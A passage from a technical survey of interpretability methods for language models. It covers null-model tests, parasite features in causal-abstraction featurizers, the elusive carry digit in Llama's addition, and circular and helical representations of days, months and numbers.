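1. Apply the interpretability method to the trained network and record its score, such as a probe's accuracy or a featurizer's IIA.
2. Create *B* null models, for example by giving the same network new random weights *B* times.
3. Apply the whole method to each null model, which includes training a new probe or featurizer.
4. Count how many null models score at least as high as the trained network, and compute

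*p* = (1 + number of null models that score at least as high) / (*B* + 1).

If the trained network is no different from the null models, *p* will be 0.05 or lower at most 5% of the time. The lowest possible value is 1/21, or about 0.048, with 20 null models, and 1/2 with only one. Comparing a trained network with a single untrained one can therefore show that a method is bad, but it can't produce a significant result.

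Suppose we applied this test to a nonlinear featurizer on the name task, with 100 untrained models as nulls. If all of them reached 100% IIA, as Sutter and colleagues' untrained models did in the main experiment, then *p* would be 101/101 = 1, however well the featurizer did on the trained model. If the test used new names, the trained and untrained models could score differently.

Méloux and colleagues tried the test on linear probes, with 100 null models for each task:

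| Task | Null models | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews, from BERT | All weights random | No layer significantly better than the nulls |
| Parts of speech, from BERT | All weights random | Only the middle layers significantly better |
| Location of places, from Pythia-160M | Word vectors kept, other layers random | Final layers clearly better |

On the sentiment task, the probes beat random guessing by a wide margin at every layer, so all of them would have passed the usual comparison. Random networks probably did so well partly because the probes used an average over all the words in a text. This average still reflects which words are present, and words like "terrible" often reveal a review's sentiment.

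The part-of-speech test measures what the trained layers add. A layer can fail to beat the nulls and still contain part-of-speech information, because much of that information is already in the vectors for individual words and survives a pass through random layers.

For places, for example, the word vectors alone explained about 45% of the variation in latitude and longitude before the first layer. Random layers reduced this to about 38% by the end of the network. Trained layers kept it above that random baseline, by about 25 times the standard deviation of the null scores at the final layers.

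### Choosing a null model

A null model with all its weights randomized tests whether training mattered at all. Keeping the trained word vectors and randomizing the rest tests whether the later layers added anything. Randomizing a single block of layers tests what that block contributes, and using an earlier checkpoint tests what later training changed.

A null that works for one method may not work for another. Méloux and colleagues list random rotations of the activations as one possible null. A rotation mixes the neurons together, so it can test a claim about individual neurons. But it is no use for testing an ordinary linear probe, which can learn the same directions in their rotated positions and score just as well.

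A null can also be too easy to beat. *PhysSAE* (2026) looks for physical quantities inside neural networks that solve physics equations. These quantities usually vary smoothly across space and time. Shuffling their values between locations destroys this smoothness, so every quantity in the study easily beat a shuffled null. *PhysSAE* instead uses untrained networks and networks trained on other equations as its null, since these also compute smooth functions. A result has to exceed the 95th percentile of these networks' scores.

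With flexible featurizers, researchers have to put as much effort into the search on the null models as on the trained one. Sutter and colleagues needed higher numerical precision and a higher learning rate for the two smallest Pythia models. A researcher who tuned these settings only on the trained network, or stopped before the late drop in loss, could get low scores on the nulls and mistake them for evidence.

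The extra searches also increase the compute the test needs. Méloux and colleagues point out that many nulls take little compute because they don't require training another language model. That is true of probes, but a nonlinear featurizer needs its own training run on each null model. Even 20 nulls, about the minimum for a significant result, would require 20 more training runs.

### Readable features in random transformers

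Null models also matter for methods that do not start from a hypothesized algorithm, such as sparse autoencoders, which rewrite each activation as a sum of a few learned directions called features. Sparse autoencoders learn far too many features to inspect by hand, so researchers often have a language model describe each one and then score the descriptions.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied this procedure to Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained sparse autoencoders on the original models and on several versions with random weights, some of which kept the trained word vectors. As another control, they fed a trained model fresh random noise in place of each word's vector, so no word had a consistent vector.

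A Llama model with 70 billion parameters generated a description of each feature from examples of text where the feature was active. The same model then used the description to classify whether marked words in a passage were where the feature was active. In many settings, the features of random models scored about as well as those of trained models, while the random noise control stayed near chance. Among Pythia models, the gap between trained and random models narrowed as size increased. The autoencoders also often reconstructed the activations of trained and random models with similar accuracy.

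Heap and colleagues found that random and trained models differed in how widely each feature's activity was spread across words. In random models, features tended to respond to one word or a few. In trained models, the spread increased from layer to layer, which suggests more abstract features. A feature that responds only to the word "mango" is easy to describe correctly, so it gets a high score even though the model has computed nothing interesting.

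One possible explanation is that text already has the structure that sparse autoencoders are designed to recover. Suppose a word's vector is *x* = *Dz*, where *z* is a list of properties, few of them present at once, and *D* holds one direction for each property. Multiplying by a random weight matrix *W* gives *Wx* = (*WD*)*z*. This changes the directions but not *z*, so an autoencoder can still find it. In small simulations, Heap and colleagues also saw signs that random networks can make activations look sparser than their inputs. They leave open which effect matters more in language models.

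Their result is about the scores, which mostly do not reflect the difference in abstractness. They do not claim that sparse autoencoders find nothing extra in trained models, and they cite earlier work on chess games in which sparse autoencoders recovered much more meaningful structure from trained models than from random ones.

### When a wrong explanation beats the null

A method that beats a suitable null model has picked up something that training put into the network, but the explanation given for its score can still be wrong. For example, the first nonlinear probes on Othello-GPT did far better on the trained network than on an untrained one, even though the network stored whether each disc belonged to the player whose turn it was, and the probes computed the disc's color.

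Two explanations can also beat the null equally well. Méloux and colleagues describe a system that copies its input *X*, which is 0 or 1, into two components *A* and *B*, and outputs 1 if either of them is 1. Switching off *B* does not change the output, so *A* alone seems to explain the system. Switching off *A* does not change it either, so *B* alone seems to explain it equally well. Ruling out these explanations takes a different intervention, such as setting *A* to 1 when *X* is 0. The output then changes to 1, which the *B*-only explanation does not predict. The same test on *B* rules out the *A*-only explanation.

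With flexible featurizers, extra interventions may not help. Sutter and colleagues demonstrated this on networks that they had trained to use a particular algorithm. The inputs were three pairs of objects, and the right answer was "yes" if the middle pair matched and at least one of the others did too. They considered two algorithms:

- The first computes "the first and middle pairs match" and "the middle and last pairs match", and answers "yes" if either is true.
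- The second computes "the middle pair matches" and "the first or last pair matches", and answers "yes" if both are true.

In a network trained to hold the first algorithm's variables in its second layer, a rotation gave almost perfect interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) in that layer for this algorithm but only about 75% for the other. Replacing the rotation with a reversible network almost eliminated the difference. In another network, trained on the second algorithm, a rotation gave almost perfect IIA for that algorithm and about 65% for the first, while a reversible network gave 100% for both.

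The reversible featurizer must have used more than the two variables that the first network had learned to store. When the middle pair doesn't match in the base input, both stored variables are false, whether or not the outer pairs match. Under the second algorithm, swapping in "the middle pair matches" changes the answer to "yes" if the first pair matches, but leaves it at "no" if neither outer pair does. Since the stored variables are the same in both cases, the featurizer must distinguish them using other information in the activation.

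Untrained networks often reached over 80% IIA on this task with nonlinear featurizers, so a nearly perfect score could well beat theirs. But both algorithms got nearly perfect scores, so comparing those scores with the ones from untrained networks gives no reason to prefer the algorithm that the trained network had learned.

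## The carry digit in Llama's addition

Several groups have looked for the carry digit in Llama 3.1 8B, a language model that gets more than 99% of two-digit additions right. They started with rotations and then tried more flexible maps until one passed the test, though it probably did so without finding a carry.

### What the benchmark tests

*MIB* hypothesizes that Llama uses the schoolbook algorithm, in which the ones digits affect the answer's higher digits only through the carry. Setting the carry to 0 in 17 + 25 should therefore change the answer from 42 to 32.

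Half of the benchmark's test pairs are random. The other half always differ in the carry but share as much else as possible. For example, the base 17 + 75 = 92 and the source 11 + 71 = 82 have the same tens digits and the same last digit in the answer. Swapping the carry should turn 92 into 82, but copying the whole activation could also produce 82, because that is the source's answer. This kind of pair therefore can't show that a featurizer has isolated the carry. Random pairs can separate the two cases. With the base 17 + 25 = 42 and the source 30 + 47 = 77, swapping only the carry should give 32, while copying the whole activation would give 77.

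A swap that does nothing succeeds on about half of the random pairs and on none of the others, or about 25% overall. These are the benchmark's results in percent, averaged over layers, with the best layer in parentheses:

| What the intervention swaps | Gemma-2 2B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Directions found by distributed alignment search (DAS) | 31 (35) | 54 (65) |
| Selected neurons | 33 (43) | 47 (58) |
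| Selected sparse autoencoder features | 32 (44) | 38 (55) |
| The whole activation | 29 (35) | 35 (45) |

*MIB* describes the Gemma results as chance-level and the Llama results as showing only faint signs of success. By comparison, DAS averaged 94% on Llama for the answer variable in multiple-choice questions. The two models' results may differ because Llama encodes a multi-digit number as one token, while Gemma splits it into digits.

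The benchmark paper gives two possible explanations for the failure. The models may add without a carry variable, or they may store the carry nonlinearly, perhaps in something like an onion code. The paper also expresses the hope that more complex featurizers would do better.

### Nonlinear entries in a shared task

Researchers had a chance to try this in a competition built on the benchmark, which Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025) describe in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*. One team entered two nonlinear extensions of DAS. The larger one passes the features *x* through a small neural network:

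*h* = GELU(*W*ᵤ*x*), *x̂* = tanh(*W*_d *h*)

The matrix *W*ᵤ expands the features into a longer list, GELU bends each entry by shrinking negative values toward zero, *W*_d compresses the list again, and tanh squashes every entry to between −1 and 1. The smaller version keeps only the tanh. These are the average scores, in percent:

| Variable | Model | DAS | With tanh | With the small network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
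| A city's continent | Llama | 75 | 84 | 83 |
| A city's country | Llama | 58 | 70 | 70 |
| A city's language | Llama | 63 | 72 | 72 |
| Multiple choice: the answer | Qwen-2.5 | 86 | 90 | 89 |
| Multiple choice: its position | Qwen-2.5 | 78 | 78 | 81 |
| Multiple choice: its position | Llama | 77 | no entry | 81 |
| Carry digit | Llama | 54 | 53 | no entry |

The gains were largest for the facts about cities, where the two versions did about equally well. On the carry, the tanh version's best layer reached 65%, the same as plain DAS. The team did not submit a carry score for the larger version.

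The gains are weak evidence that Llama stores facts about cities nonlinearly. According to Arad and colleagues, the added network operates only during training. If so, the scored map may still be a rotation, and the nonlinearity may only have helped the search find a better one. That is plausible because the baselines in *MIB* were not tuned exhaustively. Arad and colleagues also warn that a flexible featurizer may learn the variable itself, and they call for more controls.

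### How a linear map can imitate a carry

In 2026, several of the researchers behind the theorem about unrestricted maps reported a map that does control the carry in Llama. The map is linear. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter and colleagues argue that it nevertheless found no carry, but joined two directions that the model does not connect:

- A discriminative direction separates inputs by some property. An activation's position along it shows, for example, whether a sum has a carry.
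- A steering direction changes the output. Pushing an activation along it might raise the answer by 10, whatever the sum.

They call the combination a parasite feature, and one example is their thought experiment about a gender neuron that seems to control verbs. A simplified version of the carry shows how the arithmetic works.

Let *d* be an activation's position along the discriminative direction, +1 for sums with a carry and −1 for sums without. Let *s* be its position along the steering direction, which is 0 for every ordinary sum and never depends on *d*. Pushing *s* above 1 raises the answer by 10, and pushing it below −1 lowers the answer by 10.

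Now use the featurizer *φ*(*d*, *s*) = (*d*, *s* − *d*). Its inverse adds the first coordinate back to the second. Swapping the first coordinate gives four cases:

| Base | Source | Coordinates after the swap | Decoded (*d*, *s*) | Change in the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carry | Carry | (+1, −1) | (+1, 0) | None |
| Carry | No carry | (−1, −1) | (−1, −2) | −10 |
| No carry | Carry | (+1, +1) | (+1, +2) | +10 |
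| No carry | No carry | (−1, +1) | (−1, 0) | None |

Every row matches the carry algorithm. But the effect comes from holding *s* − *d* fixed during the swap. When *d* falls by 2, *s* must also fall by 2, which lowers the answer. With the coordinates (*d*, *s*), the same swap would leave *s* at 0 and the answer unchanged.

Sutter and colleagues prove that an invertible linear map can do this in any network that has a discriminative direction and a steering direction, provided that the two are not parallel and the activations are well enough separated. In symbols, the separation condition is

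*gap* / *spread* > (*m* + *t*) / (2*c*).

The steering threshold *t* is how far along the steering direction an activation must lie to force the output one way or the other. The farthest any ordinary activation lies along that direction is *m*, and the *gap* is the shortest distance from any of them to the threshold. Each class of inputs lies at least *c* from the midpoint along the discriminative direction, and *spread* is the largest difference along that direction between two members of the same class.

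The condition allows a suitable amplification factor. The map has to amplify the difference between inputs from different classes enough to push even the least favorable activation past the threshold, without amplifying the small differences within a class so much that the output changes. In the example, *m* is 0 and *t*, *c* and *gap* are all 1, so the factor must exceed 1/2. If *d* also varied by 0.1 within each class, the factor would have to stay below 10. The featurizer above uses a factor of 1.

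The theorem also requires the model's ordinary output to agree with the algorithm's, though its statement omits this condition. For two inputs of the same class, the proof shows that the swap leaves the output unchanged and counts this as a match, but an unchanged output matches the algorithm's only if the two already agreed. They do for addition, but not for every task that Sutter and colleagues tested.

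### Gender that controls verbs

The experiments used a map only slightly more flexible than a rotation. It rotates the whole activation, applies a linear map to the first two coordinates, and leaves the rest alone. The intervention swaps the first coordinate. In practice, the linear step only stretched the two coordinates along a pair of perpendicular axes, which adds three adjustable numbers to the rotation (the angle of the axes and two stretch factors). Together with the rotation, this step can produce the featurizer in the example.

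They first tried it on a rule that no English speaker follows, that masculine subjects take singular verbs and feminine subjects take plural ones. Under this rule, "The man next to the counter" should continue with *is*, and "The woman next to the counter" with *are*. They trained the map on 400 pairs of sentences for the language model Pythia-1B and tested it on 50 others. Swapping the supposed gender feature strongly shifted the model between singular and plural verbs, and did so more consistently than swapping a single rotated direction.

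Without a swap, Pythia does not follow this rule, because all the subjects are singular. Sutter and colleagues therefore trained the map to leave the odds unchanged when both subjects had the same gender. This makes the test weaker than a full causal abstraction, which would also require Pythia to write "the woman are" without a swap. The test still shows that a property of the input can appear to control an unrelated property of the output.

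Llama gave a similar result on film and restaurant reviews. It had to judge the sentiment of sentences such as "The concert was impressive and rewarding", and the map learned to control that judgment through the feature for whether the subject was food or entertainment. On average, swaps between the two categories multiplied the odds of the intended judgment by 37. The test sentences used different nouns and adjectives from the training sentences, so testing on new words does not expose a parasite feature, because both directions generalize to those words and the map only has to join them.

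### Checking the carry for parasitism

Sutter and colleagues trained the map for the carry on 34,400 pairs and tested it on 1,000 others. The map succeeded, although rotations had failed. They then examined layer 20, where the map worked best, in three ways.

Sutter and colleagues began by mapping the outputs. The featurizer's linear step involves only two coordinates, which can be drawn as a plane. At each point in the plane, they placed a randomly chosen sum's activation and recorded how much the answer changed. The result looks like the example with *d* and *s*. Ordinary sums with and without a carry lie at opposite ends of one diagonal, in a band where the answer does not change. The answer rises by 10 on one side of the band and falls by 10 on the other.

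This picture does not fit a carry variable. The sums were chosen at random, so some of those whose answers fell by 10 presumably had no carry. Setting a real carry to 0 should not change such sums. For example, 30 + 47 has no carry, so the answer should stay at 77 rather than drop to 67. For comparison, Sutter and colleagues drew the same kind of map for subject-verb agreement in Pythia. There, sentences with singular and plural subjects already lay in the regions that produce singular and plural verbs, so the direction that separated the inputs could also steer the output.

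They also retrained the featurizer so that changing the carry would add or subtract a number *n* between 1 and 9 instead of 10, an effect that no addition algorithm needs. With *n* = 3, for example, removing the carry from 17 + 25 should give 39. Accuracy was at least 96.6% for every *n*. Like Hewitt and Liang's random labels for probes, this test measures what the method can achieve when there is nothing to find. This result is the strongest evidence against the carry feature, because a method that works for every *n* gives no special support to 10.

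Finally, they deleted the plane from the activations and let the model finish its additions. Accuracy was 98.8%, compared with 99.1% for the untouched model and an average of 99.12% when they deleted random planes instead. The model can therefore add almost as well without this plane. The drop is slightly larger than random deletions would suggest (their standard deviation was 0.13 points), but it amounts to about three extra mistakes per thousand sums. Sutter and colleagues note that language models can sometimes compensate for a deleted part, so the test doesn't rule out that Llama normally uses the plane.

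These results don't show that Llama adds without a carry. Sutter and colleagues point out that the carry may still exist in a nonlinear form, for instance as part of the digit and circle codes other researchers have found for numbers. It could also be at a token position they did not examine, since they trained this map only at the end of the prompt. Both of *MIB*'s explanations for the original failure remain possible.

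Whether a feature is parasitic also depends on when two directions count as unrelated, which Sutter and colleagues define only informally. They suggest that directions count as unrelated if they concern unrelated facts, such as a subject's gender and number, or if moving along one does not affect what the other does. The gender case is clear, but a carry and a change of 10 are related in arithmetic, so whether the carry is parasitic depends on the three checks.

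### An earlier dispute over ignored directions

Researchers had already argued about a similar problem with ordinary DAS. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, illustrate it with a network that copies its input *x*. The network has three neurons, *h*₁, *h*₂ and *h*₃, with the values (*x*, 0, *x*), and it outputs 2*h*₂ + *h*₃. The signal passes through *h*₃, and *h*₁ has no effect on the output. The neuron *h*₂ is dormant, meaning it could change the output but is always 0.

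Suppose the base input is 1 and the source input is 5, so the activations are (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5). Swapping *h*₃ changes the output to 5, as it should. Swapping along the direction halfway between *h*₁ and *h*₂ also changes the output to 5, because the activation becomes (3, 2, 1) and the output is 2 × 2 + 1. This swap takes the difference between the inputs from *h*₁, which doesn't affect the output, and adds half of it to *h*₂, which is 0 when the network runs normally.

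Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 Small on the task of choosing between two names. They searched two places for the variable that records which name comes first. One was the inside of an MLP layer that, according to earlier work, contributes little to the task. The other was the residual stream, the running total to which every layer of a transformer adds its output. The MLP layer expands its input to 3,072 numbers and then compresses them to 768, so at least three quarters of the dimensions inside it have no effect on its output.

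They measured how much of the model's preference for the right name each swap removed, where more than 100% means that the model came to prefer the wrong name on average:

| What they swapped | Preference removed | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Direction inside the MLP layer | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without the part that the layer's output ignores | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| The whole activation inside the MLP layer | −8% | 0.0% |
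| Direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without the part that the relevant attention heads ignore | 127.5% | 63.1% |

Most of the MLP direction's effect depended on the ignored part, while the residual stream direction kept nearly all of its effect. Makelov and colleagues even found an effective direction after replacing the MLP layer's weights with random ones. They recommended searching in the residual stream, which all information at a position has to pass through, and checking a feature by more than its effect on the output.

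Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, rejected the word "illusion". They argued that activations naturally vary in directions that later layers ignore, so a correct feature will often include such a direction. They also considered the effect in GPT-2 too weak to matter, because it flipped at most 4.2% of answers in the MLP layers, although the model gets 91.6% of the task right. Makelov and colleagues had defended their measure by arguing that several parts of a model often share a signal, so one part can matter without flipping the answer alone.

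Wu and colleagues applied the test to *h*₃, the neuron that transmits the signal in the three-neuron network, to show that the test is faulty. Removing the ignored part of *h*₃ leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). Swapping along this vector changes the output from 1 to only 1.8, which is 20% of the full effect, so a good feature fails the test.

That figure depends on using the shortened vector without rescaling it. If it is first rescaled to length 1, as Makelov and colleagues did in their experiments, the swap changes the output all the way to 5, and *h*₃ passes. Wu and colleagues say that rescaling would make the failure worse, but it removes the failure. Their broader criticism of the example still holds, because the illusory direction now passes too. Without its ignored part, it also points along (0, 2, 1), the only direction that affects this network's output. The test therefore cannot distinguish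 the two in the three-neuron network, although there is more scope to do so in a real MLP layer, where the output depends on hundreds of directions.

Both sides accept that the distinction between the neurons in this network depends partly on how the network is described. After a suitable rotation, the illusory direction takes over the role of *h*₃. Makelov and colleagues reply that a similar rotation in a real transformer would have to mix separate components, such as an MLP layer and the residual stream, and would therefore give a worse explanation.

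Parasite features avoid much of this dispute. They do not require the model to ignore the discriminative direction in general, and the steering direction can be one that the model routinely uses. Pythia uses gender to choose between *he* and *she*, and number to choose between *is* and *are*. The connection between gender and number makes the feature spurious. Sutter and colleagues therefore regard the earlier illusion as a special case. Their swaps for arbitrary numbers succeeded at least 96.6% of the time, which also addresses the complaint about weak effects. They found their features in the residual stream, so searching there is not enough to avoid the problem.

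### Activations outside the usual range

A swap can also mislead by creating an activation the network never produces on its own. In the example with *d* and *s*, ordinary activations lie at (+1, 0) and (−1, 0), while successful swaps create (+1, +2) and (−1, −2). Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, studied how often this happens and when it matters.

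Altering activations without shifting them away from ordinary ones is hard. Suppose a network's activations fill a disc of radius 1 centered at the origin. Taking the first coordinate from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which lies outside the disc, about 1.41 from its center. The same can happen with almost any shape other than a box aligned with the coordinates. Grant and colleagues also measured the distance between ordinary and altered activations for three common methods, including a version of DAS, and found that all three shifted the activations.

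A shift in an activation can be harmless if its direction doesn't affect the next layer's output, or if the network uses only the sign of a value and the swap changes only its size. But whether it is harmless depends on the claim, because a change that cancels out in a layer's total output can still invalidate a claim about one of the weights inside that layer.

Harmful shifts activate what Grant and colleagues call hidden pathways. For example, suppose a small network has three units and outputs "A" if any of them is active. The first two respond to ordinary inputs of class A, and the third is inactive for all ordinary inputs. A common way to change an activation from class B to class A is to add the average difference between the two classes. For one class B input, this produces the output "A", but only by activating the third unit. The network never uses this pathway for ordinary inputs,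 so the intervention can wrongly seem to confirm that the network recognizes class A by the average difference.

A shift in the activations can also go unnoticed until the context changes. Grant and colleagues extended the network with a third answer, "C", and a context signal. A signal of 0.9 produces "C" only after the intervention. A researcher who tested only weaker signals would see the expected answer every time. Since nobody can test every context, Grant and colleagues recommend reporting how far an intervention moves the activations and testing it in several contexts.

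Their proposed fix adds a penalty when training the featurizer. For each swap, they average ordinary activations that have the variable values the swap should produce, and penalize the altered activation's distance from this average. On a 7-billion-parameter language model, a small penalty reduced the shift without lowering interchange-intervention accuracy (IIA). On artificial data, applying the penalty only to the relevant directions reduced the shift from 0.032 to 0.007 on their measure, and the resulting featurizers worked better on classes outside their training data.

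The penalty should make some parasite features harder to learn. In the carry example, an activation without a carry normally has *s* = 0, so the penalty pulls *s* back toward 0, where the swap stops working. But neither paper tests this, and the outcome would depend on the weight of the penalty. Grant and colleagues acknowledge that hidden pathways may remain even when shifts are smaller, and that they have no general way to tell harmful shifts from harmless ones. Distance from the usual range is also a poor warning sign if a parasite feature moves an activation to a point the model reaches with other inputs, which Sutter and colleagues say may happen.

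### Why linear maps are not a safeguard

Linear maps can produce spurious features, as can the unrestricted maps in the theorem. On Llama's carry, three extra numbers turned a linear map's failure into an apparent success. Rotations, which are more restricted, did fail on the carry, but they can also produce spurious features.

A rotation must read and write along the same direction, so it cannot amplify a small difference between inputs into a large push on the output. In the example, a direction at 45 degrees between *d* and *s* turns a difference of 2 in *d* into a push of 1 on *s*, which only just reaches the threshold. If the two classes were twice as far apart, the push would be 2 and the swap would work. Sutter and colleagues prove in a second theorem that a rotation can produce a parasite feature if the classes are far enough apart relative to the steering threshold and there is little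 variation within each class.

This also happens in practice. In a repeat of the gender task on GPT-2 Medium, a plain rotation did as well as the more flexible map. In its best layer, the rotation multiplied the odds of the intended verb form by about 13. In Qwen2-1.5B, the best rotation multiplied those odds by about 8 and the more flexible map by about 17. How much protection a rotation offers therefore depends on the model's geometry, which researchers don't know in advance.

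Restricting the maps also has a drawback, because rotations cannot isolate variables such as the positions in an onion code. Sutter and colleagues accept that researchers will need more expressive maps when simple ones fail, and ask them to check the results for parasitism. *MIB*'s score omits this check and measures only how well a featurizer makes the outputs match the algorithm, so the map that attached Llama's carry to an unrelated steering direction would count as progress on the benchmark.

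## Days, months and numbers on curves

Csordás and colleagues found onion codes, which rotations fail on, in small recurrent networks trained on one artificial task. It is less clear whether a pretrained language model holds any variable that linear maps cannot isolate. The best-known candidates are days, months and numbers, whose activations lie on circles and other curves.

### How researchers found the circles

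Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, searched GPT-2 and Mistral 7B for features that need more than one dimension. Latitude and longitude, for example, take up two dimensions, but if they vary independently they are two one-dimensional features. The paper therefore calls a feature irreducible only if no rotation or shift splits it into parts that vary independently or are never active together.

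They started from the directions that sparse autoencoders had learned:

1. Group the directions that point in similar ways.
2. Rebuild each activation using only the directions in one group.
3. Plot the results along their main axes of variation, and score how hard they are to split.

In GPT-2, three of the 1,000 groups formed circles, one with the days of the week in order, one with the months and one with the years of the 20th century. All three ranked in the top 28 for irreducibility.

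To test whether models use the circles, Engels and colleagues gave them prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral got 31 of the 49 weekday problems and 125 of the 144 month problems right, and Llama 3 8B got 29 and 143. GPT-2 got only 8 and 10, about as many as random guessing would get, even though it also has the circles.

For the two models that could do the task, they fitted a linear probe that maps the activation for day *k* to the point (cos 2π*k*/7, sin 2π*k*/7). To change Monday to Friday, they wrote Friday's point into the activation at the word "Monday" and set the rest of the activation to its average over all prompts. In early layers, this worked almost as well as copying the whole activation from a prompt about Friday. In Mistral, they also tried points inside and outside the circle, and the angle determined which day the model used.

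The circle therefore contains enough information for these models to identify the day mentioned in the prompt. The intervention averages out the rest of the activation, so it does not show that the circle isolates the day from other information.

### A curved feature in a flat plane

A linear map can isolate a circle even though the circle is curved. Suppose a model places January at (1, 0), April at (0, 1), July at (−1, 0) and October at (0, −1), with the other months in between. If the base is January and the source is April, swapping only the first coordinate gives (0, 0), the center of the circle, which represents no month. Swapping both coordinates gives (0, 1), which is April. Distributed alignment search (DAS) can swap two coordinates as easily as one, so a rotation is enough to isolate the circle. Engels and colleagues agree that their circles are linear in this sense, and say they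 called them nonlinear only because each circle needs more than one dimension.

Suppose the distance from the center also carries information, such as how strongly the text suggests the month. Let the base be a strong January, (2, 0), and the source a weak April, (0, 1). Changing only the month should give a strong April, (0, 2), but swapping in both of the source's coordinates gives (0, 1) and loses the strength. No other linear swap works either, because it would have to transfer the whole difference between January and April, which points along (−1, 1), and between January and July, which points along (−1, 0). A linear map that transfers both also transfers every other difference in the plane, including differences in strength. A featurizer whose coordinates are the angle and the distance separates the two variables exactly.

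GPT-2's circles come close to this case. Their radius varies with what Engels and colleagues call intensity, which makes the full shape more like a cone. But the researchers measured only which day a model predicted after their interventions, so the results don't show that a model uses intensity as a separate variable.

### Llama adds months in base 10

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) found that Llama 3.1 8B computes the month six months after August by treating August as 8, adding 6 to get 14, and then converting 14 to February. It does not start at August and turn halfway around the circle of months, as the circle might suggest.

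They used DAS with flat subspaces of up to 16 dimensions to track the variables at the last token of the prompt. Just before the MLP in layer 18, they could swap the starting month with over 95% interchange-intervention accuracy (IIA). Just after it, IIA for the starting month fell by about 80 points, while IIA for the answer reached 100%. If the model had computed the answer by rotating around the circle, the answer's circle should have been present at this point, but probes could not reliably find it until layers 22 to 25.

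Swaps between different tasks showed that layer 18 holds the sum itself, not just the month it stands for. When Feucht and colleagues copied the relevant subspace from the prompt "6+8=" into a question about months, Llama tended to answer "February". Copying from "six months after August" into an addition prompt tended to produce 14. Activations for sums of 3 and 15 produced different numbers, although both sums stand for March. Even when the month question was one Llama got wrong, 63% of these swaps produced the right sum. This is consistent with Llama's errors on month questions, since it was always right when the sum was at most 12 but only 55% right when it had to wrap around to a new year.

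Much of the addition depends on 28 neurons, about 0.2% of those in the layer's MLP. Switching them off cut accuracy on plain addition from 95% to 24%, while switching off all the other neurons in that MLP cut it only to 86%. Each of the 28 responds periodically to the sum, with a period of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100. None has a period of 7 or 12, which the model would need to calculate directly with weekdays or months.

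This result is consistent with the earlier interventions on the circle, which changed the day at the word that names it. A model has to represent the day mentioned in the question regardless of how it does the addition. But the result shows that a variable's shape does not reliably indicate which algorithm uses it.

### Two accounts of how models store numbers

The periods that Feucht and colleagues found are relevant to an older disagreement about how models represent numbers. In *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, Levy and Geva (2024) argued that models represent each decimal digit on its own circle. Their circular probes recovered all the digits of new numbers 91% of the time in Llama 3 8B and 92% in Mistral 7B. Accuracy was mostly below 20% when they wrote the numbers in other bases. A probe that used a single circle for the whole value succeeded less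 than 1% of the time.

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, instead proposed a generalized helix, which combines a straight line with several circles. They model the activation for the number *a* as *C* times the list

*a*, cos(2π*a*/*T*), sin(2π*a*/*T*), for *T* = 2, 5, 10 and 100,

where *C* is a matrix fitted by linear regression. In GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, they inserted different approximations of the activation for *a* into a prompt with another number in its place. The table shows how much each raised the model's score for the answer *a* + *b*, at the best layer:

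| What they inserted | Rise in score |
|---|---|
| The real activation | 8.34 |
| Helix | 7.21 |
| Circles without the line | 6.83 |
| The activation's nine main directions | 6.13 |
| Polynomial with nine terms | 3.09 |

The accounts all describe the ones digit with a circle of period 10, but they differ on the tens. If the tens digit has its own circle, 30 and 39 share a point on it, and 40 is 36 degrees away. On the helix's circle of period 100, 39 is 3.6 degrees from 40 and 32.4 degrees from 30. A probe for the tens digit could score well in either case.

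Levy and Geva also edited the digits in Llama 3 8B by flipping one circle, which should add 5 to that digit and turn 375 into 325, for example. Only 10% to 15% of the edits gave exactly the right number, although about half came close. The helix suggests one possible reason. Changing 12 to 17 should flip both the circle of period 10 and the circle of period 2, which records whether a number is even. Editing only the first circle would leave the second wrong. Levy and Geva themselves suggest that the model may have other representations of the number.

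The neurons that Feucht and colleagues studied fit a helix better than they fit a representation of separate digits. Two of them track whether the sum is even, and switching off only those two shifted probability to neighboring answers with the wrong parity. But the helix is incomplete, since the activation's nine main directions did better on three of five other numerical tasks. Kantamneni and Tegmark also found that a helix for *a* + *b* explained the last token's activations less well in Llama than in GPT-J, and they think Llama probably uses a modified algorithm.

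Adding on circles may also explain why nobody has found a convincing carry digit in Llama. To add 17 and 25 on the circle of period 10, a model turns 7 steps and then 5, ending at 2. On the circle of period 100, it turns 17 steps and then 25, ending at 42. Neither calculation uses a carry. Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate how GPT-J combines the angles, but they found that when the model's answer was 10 too low, the sum was no more likely than usual to need a carry.

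### Steering along the curve

If activations lie on a curve, a straight line between two of them leaves the curve. In the example with months, a straight line from January to July passes through (0, 0), while the path around the circle passes through April. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues, 2026) compares these two ways of changing an activation. Its method moves the activation along a manifold, which is a smooth curve or surface.

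They worked mainly with Llama 3.1 8B, on simple additions with weekdays, months, letters and ages:

1. Reduce the activations in layer 28 to 64 dimensions, and average those that share a correct answer.
2. Fit a smooth curve *s*(*u*) through the averages, where *u* is the position along the curve.
3. To steer from *u*₀ to *u*₁, replace the activation with *s*((1 − *t*)*u*₀ + *tu*₁) as *t* goes from 0 to 1. Linear steering uses (1 − *t*)*h*₀ + *th*₁ instead, where *h*₀ and *h*₁ are the activations at the two ends.

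They fitted a second curve to the model's ordinary output probabilities. The table shows how well distances between activations correlate with distances along this output curve, and how far the outputs strayed from it during steering (lower is better):

| Task | Correlation, along the curve | Correlation, straight line | Straying, along the curve | Straying, straight line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.34 | 0.93 |
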